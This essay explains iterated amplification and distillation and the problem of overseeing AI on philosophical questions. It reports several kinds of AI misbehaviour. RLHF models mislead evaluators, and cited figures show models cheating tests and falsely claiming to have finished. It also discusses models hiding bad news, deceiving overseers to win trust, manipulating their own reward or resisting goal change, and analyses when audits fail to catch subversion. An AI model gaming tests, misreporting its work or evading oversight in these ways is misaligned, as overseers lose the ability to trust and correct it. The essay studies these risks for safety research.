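# Iterated amplification and distillation, and whether AI systems can learn to do philosophy well enough to be safe

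## The problem of overseeing AI on questions people cannot settle

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification and distillation as a way to train AI systems that would be more capable than people and still try to help the people in charge of them. In the amplification step, a person directs many copies of an AI model at once, which makes a slower but more capable system. In the distillation step, a fast model learns to reproduce what the slow system does or approves of. The two steps repeat, so that each new model helps oversee the training of the next. In this literature, the overseer is whoever supplies the training signal, either a person alone or a person helped by AI systems.

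Iterated amplification and distillation is a response to the problem that people can use their own judgment to train an AI system only if that judgment is reliable. Nobody knows how reliable it is on questions like the moral standing of insects. Since 2018, researchers have debated whether AI systems could learn to reason well about such questions during training, or whether people would first have to work out what counts as good reasoning about them.

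### Why human feedback stops working

The standard way to shape a language model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare the model's answers and pick the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. The truth of an answer affects this training only through people's preferences, so the method works well when people can tell which answers are right. Otherwise, training pushes the model just as hard towards answers people approve of, even if those answers are wrong.

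How much this matters depends on the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has a clear standard of success, like proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no such standard, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Fuzziness alone does little harm. For example, few people could write down a rule for what counts as a picture of a bus, but anyone can recognize one. The more serious problem is what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack a clear standard and which people also systematically misjudge. One example is deciding what a large set of related experiments shows overall.

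Evaluators' systematic errors matter more than their random ones, because random errors mostly average out over thousands of ratings, while the model learns to exploit a consistent blind spot. Suppose a model makes a hundred kinds of mistake and its reviewers reliably catch ninety. Training removes those ninety and leaves the ten that the reviewers cannot see, so they now find nothing wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure. They add that AI systems make mistakes no person would make, which reviewers have no practice in spotting. For example, a research agent that writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden objective) might give the file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

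*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides experimental evidence of the gap between approval and correctness. After RLHF, evaluators approved of the models' output more often, though it was not necessarily more correct, and the evaluators' own error rate rose. In question answering, they marked more wrong arguments as right with complete confidence. They also passed more faulty programs, mostly at 75% confidence. Comparison models trained on a reward that tracked actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This indicates that the flawed reward signal caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

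Those models are old now, but newer ones have related faults. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch such cheating and false claims because whoever set the task knew it was impossible, so the worry is about tasks where nobody knows whether a solution exists.

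Science has made progress for centuries despite poor judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium for light to travel through, and gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. But this kind of correction requires clear results and mistakes that people survive. If people wrongly judge an AI system to be safe, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues see two remaining options. Developers can train on tasks people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to the rest, or they can improve the training signal on the hard tasks, for instance by breaking them into parts that people can judge. Researchers call the second option scalable oversight, and iterated amplification is one version of it.

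### Philosophy as the extreme case

If people misjudge whether an AI system is safe, the truth could still come to light, though perhaps too late. Many philosophical questions may have no fact that could come to light in this way. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith groups philosophy with futurism and some political debate as fields where people have to rely on "just thinking about it", and finds humanity's record of consensus there much weaker than in ordinary science. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he suggests that philosophy, and especially ethics, may be the hardest of these to evaluate. People can check a forecast about 2030 when the year arrives, and until then they can grade the forecaster on shorter-term questions. Someone who argues that a new system is safe can practise on systems where mistakes do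 little harm. Ethics never provides this kind of feedback. Even if moral opinion converges over the decades, that doesn't show it has converged on the right answer.

Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. A proof ends the argument in mathematics, but in philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument that would end every dispute. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can go back and overwrite its own output. The computer may settle on the right answer and never change it again, but nobody reading the output can tell whether that has happened yet. An overseer in this position has neither the right answer nor a test that would identify it if an AI system produced it.

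A powerful system could still have to act on questions people cannot settle, such as which beings matter morally. Dai mentions insects and reinforcement-learning algorithms (programs that learn from reward) as cases people are unsure about. Carlsmith asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the case. A system that ran a country's farms or launched billions of learning programs would act on some answer even if nobody had given it one. There are so many insects that a small change in how much each one counts could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

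Another hard question is how to weigh tiny chances of vast outcomes. Suppose a system can save 1,000 lives for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a billion billion. The usual rule multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. Since 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁸ = 10⁶, the gamble is worth a million lives, a thousand times more than the sure thing, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Many people find this hard to accept. But a rule that ignores every chance below some threshold has a problem too, because someone could divide a serious risk into a million smaller ones, each below the threshold, and ignore them all. Experience won't help much in choosing between the rules, because gambles like this almost never pay off, as followers of either rule would expect.

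The third case is whether human values can themselves be mistaken. Almost everyone now thinks that people who accepted slavery in 1600 were wrong, but it is much less clear what they were wrong about. If there are moral facts, they missed one, and people today are presumably missing others, so a system that faithfully serves present values would help to entrench the errors. If there are no such facts, a system that tries to correct human values may just be overriding people. Which design is safer therefore depends on whether there are moral facts. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025), Dai raises a related problem for corrigible systems, which are disposed to keep their operators informed and in charge and to help them find and fix faults. If people are poor philosophers, such a system will often have to accept "correction" from operators who are wrong about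 very important matters, and it is hard to say why it should do so if it is a better philosopher than they are.

### Alignment and competence

None of this is part of the alignment problem as Christiano defines it. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition covers motive and leaves out knowledge and ability. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An aligned system can misread an instruction, fail to see a harmful side effect, make moral errors, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano wanted a term that would separate this problem from others, such as "solving philosophy", and thought that many of the problems included in a broader definition were much less urgent and would probably need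 totally different techniques. Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise, and that "what H wants" is more problematic than "trying". Christiano gave the same definition, under the name "intent alignment", in an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021).

So an aligned system may lack philosophical competence, the ability to reason well about questions that people have no agreed method for answering. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is, what makes it succeed, and how one might automate it.

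In posts from April 2018, Alex Zhu used a broader term, metaphilosophical competence, for whatever protects a reasoner with great power from two dangers. Zhu worried that such a reasoner might fall into an "epistemic pit", a badly wrong conclusion that it abandons only after a very long time or never, or might take some catastrophic and irreversible step without realising it. Agent foundations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) mathematical research into exact accounts of good reasoning and decision-making. In *My take on agent foundations*, Zhu (2018) reads this research as an attempt to specify metaphilosophical competence formally, but presents this as a personal reading that MIRI had not endorsed.

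In a comment on Zhu's post, Dai objected to the term "metaphilosophical competence". Dai argued that it should ordinarily mean skill at metaphilosophy, such as the ability to work out how to teach an AI to do philosophy, but that Zhu seemed to mean a mixture of general rationality and philosophical skill. The distinction mattered to Dai because he thought MIRI's research aimed at general rationality, so even if MIRI solved every open problem on its agenda, it still could not build a philosophically competent AI.

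Zhu agreed that the term was confusing (an earlier choice, "rationality", had drawn complaints too) but defended the mixture. Zhu thought the abilities blur into one another, so that enough of any one brings the others. Someone who understands how philosophy works should be able to do it. Someone good at philosophy should be good at metaphilosophy, which is a branch of it, and should also be able to work out what acting rationally means and then do it. Zhu admitted that the step from rationality to philosophical skill was the least obvious, and supported it by comparing philosophy to science. In philosophy the data are people's intuitions about what a concept should mean, and the hypotheses are definitions meant to fit them, though the data are extremely sparse and noisy. On this view, a sufficiently rational AI would see philosophy as a variant of science and wouldn't get confused by it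 the way people do.

Dai found the conclusion plausible but the arguments for it weak. Dai argued that a person could discover a procedure for doing philosophy but be unable to carry it out efficiently. A robot could also have a philosophy module connected only to its loudspeaker, so that it described rational action perfectly but never acted on the description. Dai also asked where intuitions come from, since people have different ones and having good ones seems to be a large part of being a good philosopher.

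Dai has the stronger argument about whether general rationality leads to skill in philosophy. Zhu concedes in the comparison that there is little consensus in philosophy about what the data are, and skill at fitting theories to data doesn't obviously help someone decide what to count as data. Zhu's view implies that a system that learns to reason well in general will also learn to do philosophy well. But if Dai is right, a system could be excellent at science and poor at philosophy, and its success in science would falsely reassure people.

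### The optimistic and pessimistic approaches

The labels for this dispute come from the comments on another of Zhu's April 2018 posts. Zhu had asked readers to imagine making one person vastly more powerful and to guess how many people would be safe choices, believing that the answers would predict views about AI safety. One commenter doubted that intuitions about people would carry over to AI, and proposed dividing views by how much of alignment a learning algorithm can help to solve and how much people have to solve by hand. Supporters of "optimistic" approaches, such as amplification and distillation, expect a system to pick up certain parts of metaphilosophical competence in training, or expect fairly simple changes to the training process to supply them. Supporters of "pessimistic" approaches, such as agent foundations, don't trust learning to solve some of these problems. They think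 people must do a lot of hard work to find solutions they understand in depth before anyone can align an agent. The commenter was not sure which side was correct. The labels describe attitudes to machine learning, so a pessimist in this sense may still be quite hopeful that people will develop the theory.

The labels don't specify how much competence is enough, which depends on the goal. Avoiding catastrophe may take little. Carlsmith points out that the worst things a rogue AI could do, like killing everyone or lying about its motives, can be recognised as bad without sophisticated philosophy, and that a system which isn't rogue can often ask when it is unsure. People often get philosophical questions wrong without causing a catastrophe. Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation, because where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins is itself a philosophical question, and advanced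 systems will be in a position to manipulate the people who rely on them for further safety research.

Getting the long-run future right is much harder. Dai argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a good long-term future appears to depend on right answers to many questions that people find hard. A commenter asked whether a "pretty good" future might need far less philosophy than an optimal one. Dai thought there was a significant chance of that but that it would be unwise to rely on it. Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably needs right answers about consciousness, moral standing and the nature of ethics, but denies that anyone has to have them now or even know what procedure would find them. Much of the apparent disagreement between optimists and pessimists arises because one side is talking about surviving the arrival of powerful AI and the other about everything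 after it.

Optimists and pessimists do have some real disagreements. They differ over whether good reasoning learned on questions people can check will carry over to questions they can't, and over whether an aligned system stays aligned through many rounds of training. Pessimists also doubt two things that iterated amplification requires: that hard thinking can be divided into pieces small enough for a limited worker to handle, and that a greatly amplified reasoner can notice and recover from its own errors. Optimists would leave most of the philosophy until capable AI systems can help with it, while pessimists expect that by then people will already depend on those systems' philosophical judgment.

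## How iterated amplification and distillation works

Christiano designed iterated amplification and distillation to get around a trade-off between safety and ability. Suppose a developer wants to train an AI model as a personal assistant, a job that nobody can fully specify in advance. One method is to train the model to imitate a good human assistant. The model may pick up some human faults, but its behaviour stays within a familiar range. Its ability also stays at about the level of the person it copies.

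The developer could instead reward the model for results, such as how satisfied the client is at the end of the year. This could produce ways of working that no human assistant has thought of. But satisfaction is only a proxy for what the client wants, and the model could keep it high by hiding bad news. Even a nearly correct objective could lead to disaster, because a capable model may find the cases where pursuing the objective no longer serves the client.

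Ajeya Cotra described the trade-off in these terms in a 2018 guest post summarising Christiano's proposal. The problem is how to build an aligned system that is far more capable than the best people if narrow imitation is the only safe method. Christiano proposes to keep using imitation, but to give each new model something better to imitate. A person with a hundred competent assistants can usually do more than that person alone, so the next model learns from the whole team.

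### From ALBA to iterated amplification

Christiano published an idealised version of the idea, called HCH, in January 2016, and by that autumn had written code for a full training scheme called ALBA. The code was meant to make the proposal precise, so it ran with mocked-up AI capabilities. In the notes to the code, Christiano describes the system as theoretical and lists a number of "deal-breaking problems".

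Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) isolates the part of the scheme that makes a system stronger. Because it is hard to define good behaviour for a system that is smarter than people, Christiano proposed defining an improvement instead, meaning a procedure that uses one policy (a rule for turning inputs into actions) many times to produce a better policy. For example, suppose a question-answering system can't say on its own whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds asks it how to measure solubility, and then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. It answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

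By March 2017 Christiano regarded ALBA as one implementation of a more general strategy. He thought there was perhaps as much as a 50% chance that this strategy could eventually train harmless reinforcement learners as capable as any others. Cotra's 2018 summary used the name "iterated distillation and amplification", or IDA. In October 2018 Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei called the method iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and tried it on five toy problems.

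### The AlphaGo Zero analogy

Most explanations of the method compare it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind trained to play the board game Go without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program in *AlphaGo Zero* on 18 October, and Christiano (2017) published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* the next day.

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that, given a position, assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. The network is fast, but its guesses are very poor at first. The program can't find perfect moves by playing out every possible continuation because there are far too many, so it uses the network's guesses to choose a small number of promising ones to explore. This method, called Monte Carlo tree search, takes much longer than a single guess but usually finds a better move.

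Training then adjusts the network so that its first guess comes closer to the result of the search. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% probability, and the search shows that the move is strong and raises this to 60%. After training, the network gives the move a probability nearer 60% without searching. The next search starts from these better guesses and so finds still better moves. This continues until the search no longer changes the probabilities. In Christiano's terms, the search amplifies the network, and training distils the results of the search back into it.

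In Go, the rules determine who has won, and the program can check this at the end of every game. Christiano and colleagues say the main difference between their method and AlphaGo Zero's is that theirs has no such outside objective. When a person combines several answers into advice for a client, only the person's own judgment defines good advice. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, observed that people tend to measure a Go program on a single scale, how well it plays, without distinguishing capability from alignment. A personal assistant, however, could get better at serving the client or better at manipulating the client. AlphaGo Zero therefore supports the claim that repeated amplification and distillation can increase ability, but it is hardly evidence that the process preserves good intentions.

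This is also why Cotra's version puts a person in charge of the amplification. A tree search for plans that score well on a simple real-world goal could find plans that exploit flaws in the goal, which is the same problem that rewarding results has.

### One round after another

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the proposal, gives the procedure in one line:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

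H is a person and A[n] is the model after n rounds. In Cotra's example, H first trains A[0] to imitate a personal assistant. Cotra assumes imitation learning much better than what existed in 2018, so A[0] can write emails and arrange meetings about as well as H. It has no abilities that H lacks, but it runs much faster and H can use many copies of it at once.

In the amplification step, H handles a client's requests with the help of these copies. One copy finds the best time for the client's weekly meetings, another decides what to order for lunch, and a third balances the client's budget. H reads their results and decides what to do. Cotra calls this arrangement Amplify(H, A[0]). It is slow and expensive, but it should make better decisions than A[0] or H would alone.

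In the distillation step, a new model A[1] learns to quickly produce the same decisions as H working with several copies of A[0]. H then works with copies of A[1] and can hand over bigger pieces of work, because each copy can do by itself what used to take that team. A[2] learns from H and the copies of A[1] in the same way, and so on.

The number of simulated people grows exponentially. Suppose H uses only two copies in each round, A[0] is useless, and distillation is perfect. A[1] then imitates H working alone. A[2] imitates H with two copies of A[1], which amounts to three people, and A[3] imitates H with two of those three-person teams, which makes seven. If s[n] is the number of people whose work A[n] imitates, then s[0] = 0 and s[n+1] = 1 + 2s[n], so s[n] = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten rounds produce the equivalent of 1,023 people, and thirty rounds produce the equivalent of more than a billion. H never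 works with more than two helpers, and A[30] is still a single model that answers without any helpers.

In practice, distillation loses some ability. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Chi Nguyen writes that if amplification raises ability by a and distillation lowers it by d, a round is only worth doing when a is greater than d. Christiano's own analysis is a little more careful, because ability isn't really a single number and one system can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others. Christiano also points out that amplification has to work at every level of ability. If no amount of amplification can get a system past some level, running more rounds won't help.

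Christiano and colleagues start from a much weaker model than Cotra does. At first their model answers at random, so H ignores it and answers only the questions that are easy enough to answer alone. The model learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into easy ones for the model to answer, and the model learns the answers to the harder questions too. Having a person work through every training example would take far too much human labor, so a second model learns to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the results, and it replaces H for most of the training. The second model's job is easier than the first's because the first model supplies the answers to the subquestions.

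Christiano has also estimated how much more computation the method might need than ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose that learning the reward and making the model robust adds 10% to the computation used in training. Suppose also that the amplified overseer takes 1,000 times as much computation to run as the model, but that training consults it only once for every 10,000 times the model runs. Consulting the overseer then adds 1,000 × 0.01% = 10%, for a total of 20%. Christiano would be happy with figures like these but did not claim to have reached them. Training a series of models need not add much either. If each model takes a fifth as much computation to train as its successor, the earlier models together add 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + …, or 25%, to the computation needed to train the last.

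### What Cotra says must hold

Cotra describes Amplify and Distill as placeholders for procedures that nobody has fully worked out yet. This makes it hard to say exactly what would be enough for the method to succeed, but Cotra lists three properties that seem necessary.

Distillation and amplification must both preserve alignment. A model trained to act like an aligned overseer must not acquire new goals or lose important parts of what the overseer values, and a team of aligned copies must not start pursuing something that none of its members would want. At least some people must also be able to keep using AI assistants to become more capable without reaching a limit. This depends on whether assistants of limited ability can divide hard thinking among themselves.

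The second property can fail even when every member of the team means well. Alex Zhu gives an example in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. The operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of assistants decides that more views would help. A second group is asked to increase views without knowing why, and counts each view three times. Both groups do as they were asked, but the team as a whole is now working towards a goal that is useless to the operator.

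Cotra adds that the method must compete with ordinary AI systems on cost. The final model should be affordable to run, since it is just another trained model, but Cotra leaves open how much training would cost. The template also covers only the parts of a system that come from training, so developers who add a separate planning or search component need some other way to keep it aligned.

### HCH

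It is hard to judge whether a long series of amplifications would be safe while also worrying about errors in training, so HCH lets people consider the amplification alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, suggested the name, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano imagines a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. When Hugh uses the machine, he is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end.

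The result is an infinite tree of people. The Hugh at the top splits a question into smaller ones and passes them down, and the copies below do the same until the questions are easy enough to answer directly. The answers then go back up the tree. With two helpers per person and perfect imitation, the model A[n] from the calculation above reproduces such a tree cut off after n levels. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano argues that under some simple assumptions endless amplification converges on a fixed policy very similar to HCH. No computer could run that policy, but if HCH can't do something, no number of rounds will produce a model that can.

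Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" exactly, though he said it had plenty of problems. HCH is attractive for philosophy because it gives a precise meaning to questions like what someone would conclude about insects' moral standing after almost unlimited thought, although it leaves open whether the conclusion would be right.

People now call this original version weak HCH. Its members can only pass questions down and answers up, and each one starts fresh. In strong HCH, the members can also talk to one another directly and can read and write in a large shared memory. Messages can contain pointers, so a member can refer to a thousand-page document in that memory without reading it. The difference matters when a task depends on accumulated knowledge. In his FAQ, Zhu considers how copies of someone who doesn't know calculus might design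 a rocket. This looks very hard for weak HCH. In strong HCH, the copies could develop the mathematics over many generations, each doing a small job, and store it in the shared memory. Zhu said he was somewhat confused about how this would work in detail. According to Zhu, most people who write "HCH" mean the weak version, but Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

Christiano and colleagues use the division into subquestions only to produce training data, so neither version describes how a trained model thinks. The model is trained on questions and final answers, and may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They regard this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient. But it also means that the model may not have HCH's virtues. Every step in the tree is human reasoning that someone could read and check, while the model might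 reach the same answers by a process nobody has examined, and then behave quite differently on a new kind of question.

### Distillation by imitation and by reward

Distillation can work by imitation or by reward. With imitation, the amplified system does the task and the new model learns to predict its actions. With reward, the new model does the task, the amplified system scores the result, and training pushes the model towards higher scores. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but expected that many important applications would need reward.

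Training the model by imitation and training it by reward seem to carry different risks. A commenter on Cotra's summary thought the imitation version was safe, because a perfect imitator of a group of people is about as safe as the group, but thought the reward version was unsafe and asked for separate names for the two designs. The argument for imitation depends heavily on the imitation being accurate. A model that is weaker than the amplified system can't reproduce everything it does, and may copy how a good answer looks without what made it good. A reward lets the model find an answer it can produce, but brings back the main weakness of RLHF, with the amplified system in place of the human judges.

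Christiano tries to reduce this danger by rewarding a model for individual actions that its overseer approves of, instead of for long-run results. Zhu compares this to the overseer rating each action from 1 to 5 when they see it. A model trained this way has no direct reason to produce some distant outcome. Zhu also argues that it needs only a crude understanding of people to predict that they would rate an attempt to kill or manipulate them very low.

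Another commenter asked whether such a model might create situations in which its actions would look especially good, like a villain who causes a public threat in order to be seen defeating it. The reply was to reward each action by how much it improves matters. If V₀ is how good the situation seems before an action and V₁ how good it seems afterwards, the reward is V₁ − V₀, and the villain loses as much by creating the threat as he gains by removing it. But this has an awkward consequence over a long series of actions, because the intermediate values cancel:

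(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_{T−1}) = V_T − V₀

A model that maximises total reward optimises for how good the final situation looks, which approval was supposed to avoid. The defence was that this is acceptable over short periods, when the overseer can still understand the actions themselves and doesn't have to judge them by their visible results. So the safety of the reward version depends on how well the overseer understands what the model is doing.

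### Why alignment is meant to come from oversight

In Christiano's plan, imitation mainly gets each new model started, and supervision by the amplified system provides most of the assurance that the model is aligned. Zhu's FAQ notes that people often mistake the plan for copying an aligned assistant over and over, much as AlphaGo Zero copies its own search. Small errors would build up over a hundred rounds of such copying. Christiano also wants the models to be corrigible, so that they ask their overseers when unsure what people would approve of.

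The overseer needs to be stronger than the model it supervises, and the order of the steps is supposed to guarantee this. Zhu describes each round as two steps forward and one step back. The new model is stronger than any one of the copies that trained it, but much weaker than all of them working together with a person. That team should be able to examine a plan thoroughly enough to recognise subversion that a single copy might miss.

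Thorough examinations require a great deal of resources, so the amplified system performs them rarely and at random. It asks the model why it acted as it did, follows up on the answers in any level of detail, and gives a very heavy penalty if it finds subversive reasoning. Zhu compares this to a tax audit. Most people who were 99% sure of getting away with tax evasion would still pay their taxes if the punishment were severe enough.

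Some arithmetic shows what this requires. Suppose a subversive act is worth g to the model if it goes unnoticed and costs it P if the overseer notices. If the overseer audits a fraction q of actions, and an audit exposes subversion with probability c, the act has a negative expected value only when

qc × P > (1 − qc) × g

If audits cover 1% of actions and always expose subversion, P must be more than 99 times g. If each audit has only a 10% chance of exposing it, P must be more than 999 times g. If audits can't expose it at all, c is zero and no penalty is large enough. Heavier penalties can make up for rare audits, but not for an overseer that doesn't understand the answers it gets. The comparison with tax also assumes that the model weighs penalties as a taxpayer would, but training may remove only the kinds of behaviour that audits have caught.

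Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for the task of understanding the model well enough to oversee it. The overseer needs to know both what the model did and why. In one of Christiano's examples, the overseer wants a model to produce original art. The picture may look excellent, but the overseer can't tell whether it is original or copied from an obscure work, while the model has the information needed to tell. Nguyen describes a worse case, in which a model does something good to gain the overseer's trust and deceive it later. An overseer that looks only at the action would reward this.

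To deal with such cases, Christiano hoped to build an overseer with ascription universality. Roughly, this property requires the overseer's beliefs to be at least as good as those of any sufficiently simpler system on every question, including questions about that system's workings. If the amplified system had this property and the new model were sufficiently simpler, the overseer would know everything relevant that the model knew.

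Nobody had shown how to build such an overseer. Zhu concedes that a model's explanations aren't guaranteed to match its actual reasoning, and argues only that honesty is probably the easiest way for the model to earn a high reward, because false explanations tend to be inconsistent. Producing understandable descriptions of a model's thinking was a major open problem for Christiano's plan and for AI safety generally, and it was the part Christiano worked on most in 2018.

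Instead of keeping a separate model for each round, developers could train one model continuously and let the overseer use copies of it as assistants. This would be more efficient, but the model could then manipulate its own reward, and the manipulated reward would encourage more manipulation. Christiano suggested that the person could sometimes judge without the model's help, or that the overseer could use an older version of the model, which would restore some of the separation between rounds.

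### Reliability amplification

Even a good overseer sometimes makes mistakes, and amplification can multiply them. If a task takes ten steps, each with a 1% chance of ruining the result, the task has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, chance of failing. If the next model learns from that process and then carries out each of ten steps in a larger task, the failure rate rises again, and after several rounds failure becomes almost certain. Christiano uses the term "reliability amplification" for combining copies of a model so that the group fails less often than its members do.

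The simplest way to do this is to ask several copies the same question and take a majority vote. Zhu uses the example of a system that is right 80% of the time. If three copies make their errors independently, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the group is right 89.6% of the time. In a second round, three such groups, nine copies in all, vote on the answer, which raises the accuracy to 97.0%. A third round raises it to 99.7%. In general, if three voters each fail with probability ε, their majority fails with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, which is smaller than ε whenever ε is below one half. If each copy is wrong more than half the time, voting makes the group less accurate than a single copy.

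Christiano hopes to alternate this step with the one that increases ability. Suppose the failure rate starts at ε, each round multiplies it by about ten, as in the ten-step task, and a three-way vote on the whole task then reduces it. The new failure rate is roughly 3 × (10ε)² = 300ε², which is lower than ε only if ε is below about 1 in 300. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks improves to about 3 in 10,000, but one that fails once in 100 rises to more than 2 in 100 and keeps getting worse. The method therefore needs a fairly reliable system to begin with. It also slows the system down, because copies spend some of their time checking one another's work.

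Voting on real decisions is harder than the arithmetic suggests, because a question may have many acceptable answers, and three sensible copies could recommend three different plans and leave no majority. Christiano therefore has the copies discuss the question and propose one action each. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system chooses at random among those with the most votes. This works only if good copies are better than chance at recognising good proposals. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies can't tell which answer is bad, no voting scheme will get the risk below 1%. The scheme also fails if one malicious copy is much cleverer than the others, since it could propose a plan whose dangers they can't see.

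The calculation also assumes that the copies' errors are independent, which is unlikely for copies of the same system. Suppose each copy is still right 80% of the time, but half of its errors are shared, so that on 10% of questions every copy gives the same wrong answer. One round of voting now gives 86.9% accuracy instead of 89.6%. Adding more copies can never raise this above 90%, because they would all still be wrong on that 10% of questions. Some randomness in how each copy works will help with accidental slips, but not with a mistaken belief or a bad way of reasoning that all the copies acquired in the same training. Errors in philosophy seem especially likely to be shared, since a person who finds a bad argument convincing will probably find it convincing the next time too.

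### Security amplification

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes failures that happen to one copy of an agent by chance from failures caused by a situation that would affect other copies too. Christiano imagines having an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in every million. A group of copies of Christiano could reduce this to one day in a billion, because two members are very unlikely to have the urge at once. But if a particular message produces the urge, every copy that reads the message will have it. Nguyen gives the example of Kim, who never steals for fun unless Kim's crush suggests it. Requiring two of three copies of Kim to agree gives no protection if all three hear the suggestion.

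Security amplification is meant to make such inputs harder to find. Christiano measures security by how much work it takes to find a bad input, which he thinks is more useful than measuring the share of inputs that are bad. A one-in-a-trillion bad input is no danger if nothing ever produces it, but it could be very dangerous if a clever opponent is searching for it. Training a model for an overseer's approval can itself amount to this kind of adversarial search.

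Christiano proposes meta-execution, in which each copy of the system sees only a small amount of information. Suppose a system fails completely whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". The copy in charge would learn only that a message exists and where to find its parts. Other copies would each read a word or two and answer questions about what those words mean. The system could then understand the phrase without any one copy reading all of it, and to trigger the failure an attacker would have to get a copy to produce the phrase on its own. Nguyen describes a larger example, in which a system uses the internet to explain why the Roman Empire succeeded. The copy at the top sees only the question and short reports from below, and each copy at the bottom looks up one small fact.

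It isn't clear that this would work. Christiano later added a note saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution could not work by itself. Even if this did work, it would remove only the weaknesses the system inherited from people, not any new ones that came from the learning process. Splitting work into small pieces also hides context from the assistants, and the YouTube example shows how they can go wrong when they don't know what their work is for.

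Bad arguments are harder to handle than magic phrases, because somebody has to evaluate the argument. Christiano suggests having copies check an abstract record of the evaluation, such as a claim that one statement followed from two others, so that they are less exposed to the argument's rhetoric. This should catch an argument that is persuasive only when heard in full, but not one that also persuades the copy reviewing the record and the reviewers at every level above. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example of the second kind, and was not sure that people would have any grounds for calling such an argument unreasonable if one existed.

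## The case that good reasoning can be learned

Christiano's optimistic argument requires only that a model learn enough about people to keep them informed and in charge. The people can then work on the philosophy with its help, so the model doesn't need to be a wise philosopher when training ends. Some more recent writers go further and argue that AI systems can learn to do philosophy well themselves, possibly without anyone setting out to teach them.

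### Learning what people would approve of

A model trained on approval of its individual actions, which Christiano calls an act-based agent, doesn't have to learn its overseer's values. His essay *Act based agents*, on the website Arbital, explains why such a model should tolerate errors. Suppose training has given the model a distorted picture of what its user wants. If the picture is roughly right, it still includes the facts that users like to be asked and don't like to be manipulated. So the model asks, and the answers improve the picture. Christiano compares the good-enough pictures to a massive crater surrounding the right one, and thinks training only has to land somewhere inside it.

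A system that pursues long-term goals has much less room for error than an act-based agent. It will accept correction that serves its values if they match its user's exactly, but if they differ slightly, the user becomes an obstacle. Steve Omohundro and later MIRI researchers argued that almost any goal-directed system would try to protect its goals from change. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano treats act-based agents as an exception, because overseers also have preferences about whether a model protects its goals. The model turns off when someone presses the off button because that is what the person wants at that moment, so nobody has to design a delicate balance of incentives.

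Yudkowsky objected that this seems easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replied that judging whether a described plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing a plan that would. A model clever enough to deceive people strategically should therefore be able to predict that they would object. He also expects these predictions to improve as models become more capable, so people should get plenty of evidence about them before the models are dangerous.

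That is a good reply about what a model could predict, but it assumes the overseer gets an honest and complete description of the plan, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Christiano also limits the argument to situations like those in training. For other situations, he relies on adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on those inputs.

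The approach has another drawback that matters a great deal for philosophy. Christiano says act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, so they behave wisely only if their users are wise. The users must be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. He thinks this may be realistic, since a person could spend days evaluating a decision that an AI system made in seconds, and could get help from other AI systems or trusted people. But if everyone involved reasons badly about insects, for example, their approval will reward that bad reasoning.

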